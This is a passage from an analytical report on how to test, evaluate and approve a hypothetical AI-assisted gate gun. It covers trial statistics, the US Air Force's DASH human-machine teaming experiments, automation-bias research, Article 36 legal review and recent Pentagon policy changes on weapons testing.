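Finally, the test needs an adversary, a separate group that knows how the system works and is free to try to beat it, because a script written by the gun's supplier is unlikely to include the kind of attack such a group would try. For example, the group might send ten harmless vans through in an hour, each driven to trigger a flag, and attack with the eleventh, once the guard is used to pressing "reject".

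What deserves most attention depends on how the base has divided the work. Following the Department of Defense's advice, testers would concentrate on:

- **Guard approves each shot:** whether the display lets the guard make an informed decision.
- **Guard can veto:** whether the system detects trouble and alerts the guard, and whether the guard responds well.
- **Commander sets limits in advance:** whether the gun stays within the commander's intent without help.

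No test can include every situation. Ten factors, such as light, weather and traffic, with three levels each, produce 59,049 combinations, and the Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system may face billions or trillions. Statisticians can choose as few as 15 tests that include every pair of levels, such as fog together with a lorry blocking the view. These tests are good for finding problems that arise from two conditions at once, but they may miss problems that need three, and 15 tests are far too few to estimate how often guards make mistakes.

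Tests can be dangerous too. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes a project in which analysts applied STPA before test flights of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The project had already completed the mandatory safety checks, but the analysts found 50 more safety-critical issues, including ambiguous handovers between person and machine. These findings led to 49 changes in the test procedures. The guidebook also recommends runtime assurance, a simple independent program that monitors the AI and can force it into a safe state. At the firing range, such a program could cut power whenever the gun pointed away from the targets, which would let testers try more aggressive scenarios.

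Helmer and colleagues observe that testing with people traditionally comes late in a project. A base could instead test the screen with a few guards and recorded traffic before anyone builds a gun.

### How many trials it takes

Suppose a guard faces 50 false alarms a month, or 600 a year, and correctly rejects 90% of them. The other 10% lead to 60 wrongful shots a year. To keep wrongful shots below one a year, the guard must wrongly approve fewer than 1 in 600 false alarms.

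To demonstrate this, testers present false alarms and count how often guards fire. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want a perfect result to be unlikely, say no more than 5%, if the guards are only as good as 1 in 600. This gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1/600) ≈ 1,800

For 95% confidence, the required number of trials is approximately 3 / p, which also gives 1,800. All of them must be free of errors. If guards make one mistake, the required number rises to about 2,850.

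Good guards may also fail such a test. Even if their true error rate is 1 in 6,000, ten times better than necessary, the chance of no errors in 1,800 trials is only about 74%.

Lower requirements are much easier to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that guards make at least 95% of their decisions correctly and in time, testers need 59 trials with no failures, or 93 with one. But a team that succeeds in 95 of 100 trials has not demonstrated this, since its true rate could be as low as about 90%.

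Running 1,800 trials in a simulator, with a false alarm every 2 minutes, would take 60 hours, which 30 guards could share in 2-hour sessions. But a guard who is alert in a simulator may not be alert at the real gate, where there is an alarm about every 14 hours, often in the middle of a dull shift. Collecting 1,800 false alarms at that natural rate would take three years, during which the software, the guards and the attackers would all change.

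The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but 60 trials with one guard reveal less than one trial with each of 60 guards, because some people are more careful than others. A standard correction estimates how many independent trials the results are worth:

Effective trials = total trials / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of trials per guard and r measures how similar one guard's results are to each other, from 0 to 1. With 30 guards, 60 trials each and an r of 0.05, the 1,800 trials provide only about as much information as 460 independent ones. Longer sessions can't solve this, because 30 guards can never provide more than 30 / 0.05, or 600, effective trials. The base would need more than 90 guards, which is beyond the tens of participants that Helmer and colleagues consider realistic. The correction is only rough for errors this rare. It also matters less if the base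 allows only the guards it has tested to use the gun, though that would last only until the next staff rotation.

Computer models of guards could supply any number of trials, but Helmer and colleagues say there is not yet a validated way to build them. They also know of no method shown to overcome the shortage of human trials.

### What physical and procedural limits can do

Testing alone therefore can't show that guards using RivalReveal will shoot at fewer than one innocent driver a year. The base has to reduce how often guards are in a position to make that mistake.

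The base could paint a stop line 200 metres from the gate, with a sign and a light, and require every car to stop there. A sensor in the road would keep the gun locked unless a car drove through without stopping. The base could then disconnect the gun and observe whether falsely flagged drivers stop. At 50 such drivers a month, observing 150 takes three months. If all 150 stop, the base can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 50 would drive through.

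The guard would then face at most about one false alarm a month with the gun unlocked, or 12 a year. To keep wrongful shots below one a year, the guard's error rate only has to be below 1 in 12, and 35 trials without an error would show this with 95% confidence. Because either result could be wrong, the confidence in both together is at least 90%. The base could raise that confidence with a few more trials, which is now practical.

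The 35 trials must use cars that behave like those of harmless drivers who run the stop line. Such a driver may be lost or frightened, or have failing brakes, and will look much more like an attacker than the average driver does. If the testers used ordinary traffic, they would overestimate how well the guards perform in the cases where the gun can fire.

An attacker could also exploit the lock by stopping at the line and then accelerating. The gun will stay locked, so something else has to stop the car. From a standing start, a heavily loaded car would probably need more than 10 seconds to cover the 160 metres to the last safe point. That should be long enough to raise a steel barrier. Closing the road to civilians at night can also help.

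These limits need testing too, but machinery is much easier to test than people. Engineers can complete 1,800 cycles in 30 hours by raising and lowering a barrier on an empty road once a minute. They would still have to repeat some of the cycles in frost and mud, and crash a few loaded cars into the barrier.

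## What trials of human-AI teams have found

Since 2025, the US Air Force has run a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams write AI tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control centre, and the battle managers test the tools in simulated combat in Las Vegas. The tools suggest options but don't fire weapons, so the results are more relevant to the planning aid that drafts the base commander's schedule than to the guard with 5 seconds to decide.

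| Event | What the AI tools do | Who uses them |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, mid-2025 | Work out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against a unit or object | US and Canadian battle managers |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Rank the weapons available for a target | US Air Force battle managers |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft whole courses of action, including support such as refuelling | US, Canadian and British operators |
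| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks, one after another | US Air Force and Space Force personnel |
| Joint DASH, July 2026 | Support decisions that involve both air and space forces | A crew under a Space Force officer, with Air Force battle managers |

### How much faster the tools were

Four company teams and one military team wrote the AI tools for DASH 1, according to MilitarySpot. Crews worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* gives the Air Force's initial analysis. With AI, the crews made decisions seven times as fast, dealt with twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions, or 1.5 times as many per problem. The machines made about as many errors as people did.

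The order of the two runs weakens this comparison, because everyone had already practised by the time they got the AI.

Published figures for the AI's speed in DASH 2 range from 16 to 400 times that of people. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, gives the lowest figure in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The highest comes from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), which quotes Major General Robert Claude as saying that people produced 3 plans in about 16 minutes and the AI produced 10 in roughly 8 seconds. That makes the AI 120 times as fast for the whole batch, or 400 times per plan.

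All these figures measure how quickly the software makes recommendations, not how long a person needs to check them, which may be much longer. Two suppliers' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At 5 seconds each, a crew would need 25 minutes to read the options for one problem. The tools ranked their options, so a crew could stop after the first few. In that case, the most important figure is how often the top option is valid, which can't be calculated from the share of valid options among all 6,000.

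Officials also described the quality of the DASH 2 plans differently. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The developers would need to test that change on new problems to confirm the prediction. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts this account with that of General Claude, who was more cautious and said that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. The mistakes he described were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. A crew needs more expertise to catch a mistake like that than to reject an obviously absurd plan.

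The final demonstrations in DASH 2 compared crews working alone with crews using the tools, which is the right comparison for judging a team. Researchers from the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing also collected data on workload and teamwork. But the official account includes no workload figures, and nearly all its numbers are about the software.

### The 97% figure from DASH 3

In an official release on DVIDS, the US military's media service, Ohlund reports that machines in DASH 3 made plans up to 90% faster than traditional methods and that 97% of the best machine's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. If "90% faster" means 90% less time, the machine needed about 2 minutes.

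The 97% figure is for a machine working alone. Although the experiment's name refers to human-machine teaming, the release gives no matching figure for plans that crews made with the machine's help. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the AI's outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her crew a good foundation. Without a figure for the crews' finished plans, readers can't tell whether the crews improved these drafts or added mistakes of their own.

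Comparing the best machine with typical human performance also favours the machine. Seven teams wrote tools for DASH 3. Suppose each tool made 20 plans, and each plan had an 85% chance of being valid. The chance that at least one tool would, by luck, make valid plans at least 95% of the time is about 74%. It would be fairer to compare the average tool with the average crew, or to choose the best tool on one set of problems and test it on another.

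The number of plans matters for the same reason, but the Air Force doesn't appear to have published how many plans, crews or problems there were. A tool that made 29 valid plans out of 30 would score 97%, but its true rate could be as low as about 85%. With 291 valid plans out of 300, the true rate would probably be at least 95%. Those 300 plans would provide less evidence if they all addressed the same few problems.

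The Air Force judged the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). It isn't clear who the judges were, or whether they knew which plans came from a machine. This matters because judging a plan "viable" is partly a matter of opinion. If two judges had scored each plan independently without knowing its origin, the Air Force could have reported how often they agreed.

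Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several reasons to treat the 48% figure with caution. The organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training, put them under pressure and given them one hour to solve problems involving several military services. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience with electronic warfare. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but people forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure.

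The company that made the best tool had also prepared the briefing for its software by standardising the data, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the written guidance. The reported planning time apparently excludes this work. A crew might also have done better if someone had turned its 20-page briefing into a well-organised reference sheet.

The result still has some value despite these objections. Wars do bring unfamiliar problems and too little time, and a machine that stores the range of every missile would be useful in one. But the 48% is a poor estimate of how well experienced planners do their ordinary work.

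Neither account mentions planted errors, so DASH 3 provides little evidence about whether crews would notice a bad plan. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant outputs), which is reassuring about the tools but means the crews had no chance to show that they could catch one. The experiment also did not fully integrate weather. Organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed, so the tools may have had few opportunities to make the kind of mistake that General Claude described after DASH 2.

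Drafting a course of action is also only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. Suppose, for illustration, that each step takes people 19 minutes. Cutting one step to 2 minutes would shorten planning from 247 minutes to 230, a saving of about 7%. To make planning much faster, the Air Force would have to speed up the other steps as well. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

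### Linking the tools together

The Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH) addressed that problem in May 2026. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley describes a chain of three tools: the first recommends what to do about a target, the second ranks the means of doing it, and the third adds any support the operation needs. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

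A chain of tools can be much less reliable than each tool alone. If three tools are each right 97% of the time, their mistakes are independent and no later tool corrects an earlier one, the chain is right about 91% of the time (0.97³). If each tool is right 70% of the time, the chain is right about 34% of the time. An assessor therefore needs results for the complete chain, including the people who check what passes between the tools.

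The only figure Henley gives for speed comes from one participant. Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and could complete five or six with the tool. His team had also had another week of practice by then, so the tool may not account for all of the improvement. The quality and volume of plans rose during the second week, but the developers were also changing the software based on the operators' comments.

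Those operators also served as the expert evaluators. This arrangement helps improve the software, because a developer can fix a confusing display the same afternoon. But people may judge a tool generously after helping to design it, so a separate crew should test whether the finished software works. In July, Ohlund told reporters that his team was still analysing the data and that early trends resembled those of previous experiments, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

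The next event took place in late July 2026, according to a photo caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. This time a Space Force officer led the crew. ExecutiveGov reports that the researchers collected workload data, but it gives no figures for speed or quality. An Air Force Reserve Command release describes the event as validating the idea that command decisions pose the same basic challenges in every domain. That may help the Air Force decide whether one set of tools could serve both services, but it doesn't show that the tools lead to better decisions.

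### Evidence on when people follow a machine

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, examines what people do with a machine's advice, which DASH does not show. In the experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice, and could then change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether they described the adviser as highly competent.

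People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew more. How the adviser was described also mattered, so a supplier's sales pitch could influence how guards treat a flag before they have seen the system work.

The researchers measured participants' knowledge of AI but did not assign it at random, so people who knew a little may have differed in other ways, and the result does not show that a half-day course on AI would make guards worse. The participants were also members of the public, who faced no danger and had no training in identifying aircraft. The result is still a reason for a base to test guards before and after a course, with some wrong flags included in each test.

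The broadest evidence on combined performance is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and expressed each as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. A positive value means that people and AI together did better than whatever they were compared with.

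| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People and AI together, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People and AI together, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone did better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone did better than people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. For example, in an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People did better with the AI's help, but they overruled it too often when it was right. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the combination 90%. A likely explanation is that people who know the subject well can better tell when the AI is wrong.

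This makes the missing comparison in DASH more important, because a crew that does better with a tool than without it may still do worse than the tool alone. But the losses in the meta-analysis came mainly from tasks in which people chose between options. Tasks in which they created something, such as a text, showed a small average gain, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Improving a machine's draft of an air operation may be more like creating something, while deciding whether to shoot at a flagged car is a choice between options. The experiments varied widely and mostly involved civilian tasks, so these averages can't predict the result for any one military crew.

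### Whether to let the machine decide

Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, argued in a July 2026 discussion at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies that machines can outperform human operators in some situations (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*). The meta-analysis offers some support for his position, because adding a person usually made results worse where the AI was already better. A human operator may also be too slow. If a missile will arrive in 4 seconds and the operator needs 5 to respond, it will hit before the operator can authorize a shot.

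In Military Times' *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026), Kendall says that pilots with Collaborative Combat Aircraft, semi-autonomous aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters, beat pilots without them in simulations and lose no crewed fighters. This suggests that the extra aircraft are useful, but to show that the AI decides better than a person, the Air Force would have to compare the same aircraft under human and machine control. Kendall also wants the Air Force to build trust gradually through simulations and exercises.

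*‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Michael Hiatt, the chief technology officer of Epirus, expects people to move further from the decision as they gain experience. He wants them to begin in the loop of a counter-drone defence, and eventually to start the process and then stay outside it. Epirus makes counter-drone weapons, so he has a commercial interest in this, but drones arriving in large numbers are a strong case for automation. A mistaken shot at a drone may also destroy only a machine rather than kill a driver, as it would at the gate.

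General Claude drew the opposite lesson from DASH 2. He expects to need a person in the loop for the foreseeable future to check that plans are viable and to make the decision. The best argument for his view is that a machine's advantage in a trial may disappear in situations the trial left out. The Patriot crew, for example, had too little information to correct their computer's mistake about the Tornado. A person with better or different information may catch such a mistake, but someone who sees only the computer's conclusion probably won't.

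The formula for team accuracy shows how good that person must be. The person improves accuracy only if the machine's errors that he or she corrects outnumber the correct outputs that he or she wrongly overrules:

(1 − a) × c > a × o

The better a tool is, the harder it is for a person to improve on it. Suppose a crew catches half of a tool's bad plans. If 70% of the plans are valid, the crew can wrongly reject up to 21% of the valid ones before it does more harm than good. If 97% are valid, it can wrongly reject only about 1.5% of them.

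But this counts every mistake equally. If carrying out a bad plan is 20 times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the crew working with the 97% tool can reject up to about 31% of the good plans and still be worth having. A person may reduce the team's accuracy and still make it safer. Kendall's argument is strongest where both kinds of mistake do about the same harm, or where waiting for a person is very dangerous.

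In the invented results, the guard at the gate prevents most of the wrongful shots that the AI would make alone, so the machine fails Kendall's own test of being better at controlling the gun. The barrier is a better candidate for automation, provided it rises slowly enough for an innocent driver to stop.

Calling somebody "the final decision-maker" doesn't settle the dispute. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the DASH experiments, says in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* that a human will always have that role. In the same article, Ohlund describes a human "on the loop" as somebody who makes some final decisions after the computer has made, sorted and prioritised all the recommendations. Even a commander who made every final decision this way could never see the best option. Many others use "on the loop" for a supervisor who can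 stop a machine that acts by itself.

The trials support the claim that AI tools can draft options much faster than people. They support a more modest claim about quality, that the best tools can match people and may beat them on unfamiliar problems with carefully prepared data. The published DASH results provide almost no evidence on whether trained crews catch a tool's mistakes.

### A trial for the commander's planning aid

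The base can fill that last gap for its own planning aid without a large budget. It could take 60 past situations at the gate and ask officers to draft a schedule for each, some alone and some with the aid. The aid would also produce schedules by itself. Two judges from another base would score all the schedules without knowing who or what had made them. The base would time each officer until they were ready to sign, so the total would include time spent checking.

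Some of the aid's schedules should contain a planted fault, such as an outdated traffic count. If only 3% of schedules were naturally bad, officers would have to review nearly 700 to see 20 bad ones. If officers caught 15 of 20 planted faults, the base could be 95% confident that they catch at least 54% of faults like these, assuming independent trials. That may be enough for a schedule that opens and closes the barrier, but for one that permits automatic fire, the base would need either a much better result or a second check by somebody who has not seen the aid's recommendation.

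## Deciding whether the system may be used

Suppose the base has finished testing RivalReveal and most of the results are good. Somebody now has to decide whether guards may use the gun on real traffic. Approving it too early could kill innocent drivers, and refusing it could let a car bomb reach the gate.

### Who decides, and what they must see

The project manager shouldn't make this decision, because a refusal would look like the project's failure. The base commander knows the gate well but is responsible for the people inside it, and may give the drivers too little weight. An officer one level above the commander is a better choice. That officer needs to see:

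- the exact arrangement under review, including the software version and who decides to fire;
- every test result, including failures and any trials the testers discarded;
- the conditions that nobody tested;
- the legal review;
- any objections, in the objectors' own words.

The test team should send its report straight to this officer. If it goes through the project manager, "3 failures in 60 trials" can become "95% successful", and then just "successful". The US Congress wrote this kind of independence into law in 1983, when it created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. That office reports directly to the defense secretary and to Congress, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

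The officer also needs options besides approving or rejecting the system, because officers will often approve a nearly ready system if the only alternative is to cancel it. The officer should be able to approve the gun for a few months, restrict it to certain conditions, or specify what further evidence would change the decision.

### An assurance case for the gate gun

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Its writers divide that claim into smaller claims and attach evidence to each.

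For RivalReveal, the top claim might be that the base can acceptably use the gun at this gate for the next six months, provided that a trained guard approves every shot, the stop line controls the lock and the steel barrier works. Three claims support it (all the results are invented):

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Guards will shoot at fewer than one innocent driver a year. | With the gun disconnected, all 150 falsely flagged drivers stopped at the line. In 35 trials with harmless cars that ran the line, guards never fired. | All 35 trials took place in daylight. |
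| The gun and barrier together protect the base better than the barrier alone. | In 60 staged attacks on each arrangement, the barrier alone stopped 48 cars. The barrier and gun together stopped 58. | The test drivers did not know how the lock works. |
| The gun fires only at the car the guard has chosen, and stops when told to. | It obeyed 100 stop orders, stopped all 100 times that testers cut the link, and never switched targets by itself. | The testers used a clean gun, not one that had spent a month in the dust. |

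The base also wants to use the gun at night, so it should not be approved without night trials. On the earlier estimate, guards would face up to 12 innocent drivers a year with the gun unlocked. Suppose 4 of them come after dark, when the camera shows almost nothing. If guards wrongly shot at half of those, they would shoot at 2 innocent drivers a year, even with no mistakes by day.

The base needs another 35 trials without an error, this time at night. Even a thousand more daytime trials would not help. The claim about innocent drivers would then depend on three separate results, each with 95% confidence, so the confidence in all three together would be at least 85%. Alternatively, the officer could approve the gun for daylight only, and the base could close the road to civilians at night and keep the barrier up.

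An assurance case can wrongly conclude that a system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, which is an assurance case that covers only safety. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had missed serious dangers. Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA method, has criticised safety cases because people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

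The base can reduce this bias by paying somebody to attack the argument. For each claim, that reviewer asks how the claim could be false even if the evidence is true. For instance, guards might have recognised the test cars, or the 150 drivers might have stopped because they saw observers standing by the road. The officer should read the reviewer's objections together with the case.

### The legal review

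Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol binds the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. The United States has not joined it, but its own policies require legal reviews of weapons.

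A reviewer checks whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether it would do severe and lasting damage to the environment. RivalReveal fires ordinary bullets, so it should pass all three checks. It is harder to judge whether guards can direct the gun at attackers and not at civilians.

Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal, expected use, not by every possible misuse. A rifle is lawful even though a soldier could murder somebody with it. It is reasonable to leave a soldier's mistakes with a rifle to the rules for carrying out attacks, which require people to do everything feasible to verify their targets. This is less reasonable for RivalReveal, because its design causes some of the guard's mistakes. If the screen gives a guard 5 seconds and 50 of every 52 flags are false, some wrongful shots are part of the system's normal use.

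The words "method of warfare" let the reviewer examine the gun together with the procedure for using it, so the same gun can get different answers under different procedures. If it fires at every flag, it will shoot at about 50 innocent drivers and 2 attackers a month, and it is hard to see how a reviewer could approve that. If a guard approves each shot and the stop line keeps the gun locked most of the time, the case for approval is much stronger.

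The approval should name the firing mode, the software version, the guards' training and the limits at the site. A lawyer reviewing the system can't judge these from a description of the hardware, so they need the results of the trials with guards, and preferably a test engineer to explain them. Article 36 does not set a maximum error rate. A favourable review does not make every later shot lawful, because the commander and the guard still have to take precautions each time.

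### When a software update needs a new review

Article 36 contains no list of software changes that require a new review. A workable rule is to repeat the review whenever an update changes what the gun may fire at, who decides to fire, or the evidence the reviewer relied on. For RivalReveal, that might mean:

| Change | New legal review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake in the settings menu | No | The guard's decision is the same. |
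| Retrain the AI to recognise the same cars in snow | Only if new tests give worse results than the reviewer accepted | The gun has the same task, but its errors may have changed. |
| Flag motorcycles as well as cars | Yes | Guards can now fire at a new kind of target. |
| Show "HOSTILE" for scores above 0.5 instead of 0.6 | Yes | Guards will see more false flags than the reviewer assumed. |
| Allow automatic fire | Yes | Nobody approves each shot any more. |

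A series of updates can push a system over its error limit even if each update passes its own check. Suppose guards wrongly fire at 6% of innocent drivers who run the stop line, and the reviewer accepted a limit of 1 in 12, or 8.3%. The base lets the supplier install any update that raises this rate by no more than a tenth of the previous version's rate. After four such updates, the rate could be 8.8%. The base should instead compare each update with the version that the reviewer approved. It should also repeat the full test after several updates, because changes this small are hard to detect in a few dozen trials.

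### What American and British rules require

The main American rules are the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (January 2023), on autonomy in weapons, and *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The department's two 2025 guidebooks on developmental testing add advice. The British equivalent is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI.

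| Document | Status | Demands concerning people and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the department, but not a statute | Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls. |
| Manual 5000.101 | Binding within the department for the systems it covers | Testers must plan how to evaluate the human-machine team, and check whether users can predict the system and react when it does something unexpected. |
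| Developmental test guidebooks of 2025 | Advice | Testers should examine teamwork and calibrated trust, and use more than questionnaires. |
| JSP 936, Part 1 (November 2024) | Binding within the ministry | Projects must assess ethical risks and follow the ministry's AI principles, which include human-centricity and understanding. Named senior officers oversee this. |

Directive 3000.09 requires senior Pentagon officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, so RivalReveal would not need this review as long as a guard orders each shot.

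Automatic fire is harder to classify. The directive also exempts some supervised weapons that defend occupied bases against sudden attacks, but only if they target equipment, not people. A car is equipment, but it has a driver inside, so the exemption may not apply. An assessor should ask for a written ruling before anyone builds the automatic mode.

Manual 5000.101 specifies that users must be able to predict the system's behaviour, including when it leaves the conditions it was designed for. Testers must reserve test data that the developers never see, because a supplier could otherwise train its AI on the test images and report excellent results. They must also say what changes in the system or its surroundings may require more testing. The manual has test organisations help write contracts that give them access to training data and models. Such contracts are useful to any country buying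 a gun like RivalReveal, because a buyer without this access may have to rely on the supplier's own figures.

Under British policy, it is unacceptable for a weapon to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but each project has to work out what is appropriate at its own site. None of the American or British documents sets a maximum number of wrongful shots, so the base would have to set its own thresholds.

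### What has changed in Washington since 2025

In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to cut what he called redundant and non-essential functions. He limited it to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Published figures for the size of the cut differ because some count staff and others count authorised civilian posts. The office had 94 staff before the cut, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), so the limit reduced staff by about half. Authorised civilian posts fell by about three-quarters, from 126 to 30, according to figures Warren and her colleagues cite from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

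The number of weapon programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 to 173. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. It also warned of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO identified a risk, but did not show that the cuts have already caused a weapon to fail.

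The Pentagon's weapons testing office has withdrawn its annual reports from public view, including some that had been available for years. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) cites an official's explanation that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. The concern is plausible, but the withdrawal also leaves outsiders with less independent evidence, including any foreign commander deciding whether to borrow an American system.

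In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense. He listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.

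If its power is read literally, the board could waive the test requirements in Manual 5000.101, because they are department policy. It could not waive the federal law on operational testing, but that law applies mainly to major programmes, and a gun for one gate would probably not count as one. A British or Dutch ministry cannot waive Article 36, because it is a treaty obligation.

Manual 5000.101 doesn't cover generative AI or reinforcement learning. The Department of Defense planned to extend it once the test methods matured. The models that Hegseth wants to deploy within 30 days are therefore among those with the least developed test procedures. This gap matters little for RivalReveal's classifier, which learned from labelled images, but a commander's planning aid might well use a language model.

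The strategy did not itself amend Directive 3000.09 or Manual 5000.101, but Hegseth ordered the department's AI chief to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy. An assessor should therefore check for a newer version before relying on either text. In July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still called for an update to the definitions.

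*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The new doctrine envisions moving from systems in which a human starts each action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements could be true, since the doctrine is about the future and the official was describing the present. For the gate, the change would resemble replacing approval with a veto, which led to two wrongful shots a month in the earlier calculation.

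Hegseth has gone furthest with counter-drone weapons. *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* (ExecutiveGov) reports that, under a memo he signed in September, lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Anyone who rejects a request to use such a weapon must sign an explanation. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November version has officials record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

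According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memo doesn't permit anyone to break the law or compromise public safety. It also prohibits a second safety review only when the system, configuration and use are all the same and no material change has created a new risk. That limit is sensible if "use" includes the crew and the site, because a review of a gun in an empty desert with experienced operators doesn't show that it is safe at a busy gate with new guards.

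The Pentagon is also changing who is responsible for these systems. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) describes a new portfolio manager for unmanned systems. In December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials were still setting up a separate command for autonomous warfare. An assessor working with the Pentagon should find out early who will sign the decision.

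### What international talks have settled

A treaty is unlikely to settle soon whether a system may be used. In November, states adopted a two-year mandate to "develop" an instrument, avoiding the word "negotiate" because some delegations objected to it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. The government experts who will do the work may still recommend a binding protocol, Anews reports. Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate one, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Existing humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons.

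The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produce political commitments that are not legally binding. At the latest summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, fewer than half of the attending countries endorsed the final declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

The European Union's AI Act doesn't fill the gap either, because it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the base's supplier sold the same software to a city for traffic control, the Act could apply to that use.

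### The dispute over speed

The case for moving faster is strong, because people can die while a useful system waits for approval. MeriTalk's *GAO* reports that major American weapon programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, while attackers can change their methods in a week. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth calls barriers in testing and other areas "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

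The gate example supports his argument. In the staged attacks, the barrier alone let through 12 of 60 cars, and the barrier with the gun let through 2 of 60. With 2 attackers a month, that is about 0.4 successful attacks a month without the gun and 0.07 with it. Spending three months without the gun to watch how drivers behave at the stop line would therefore lead to about one more successful attack.

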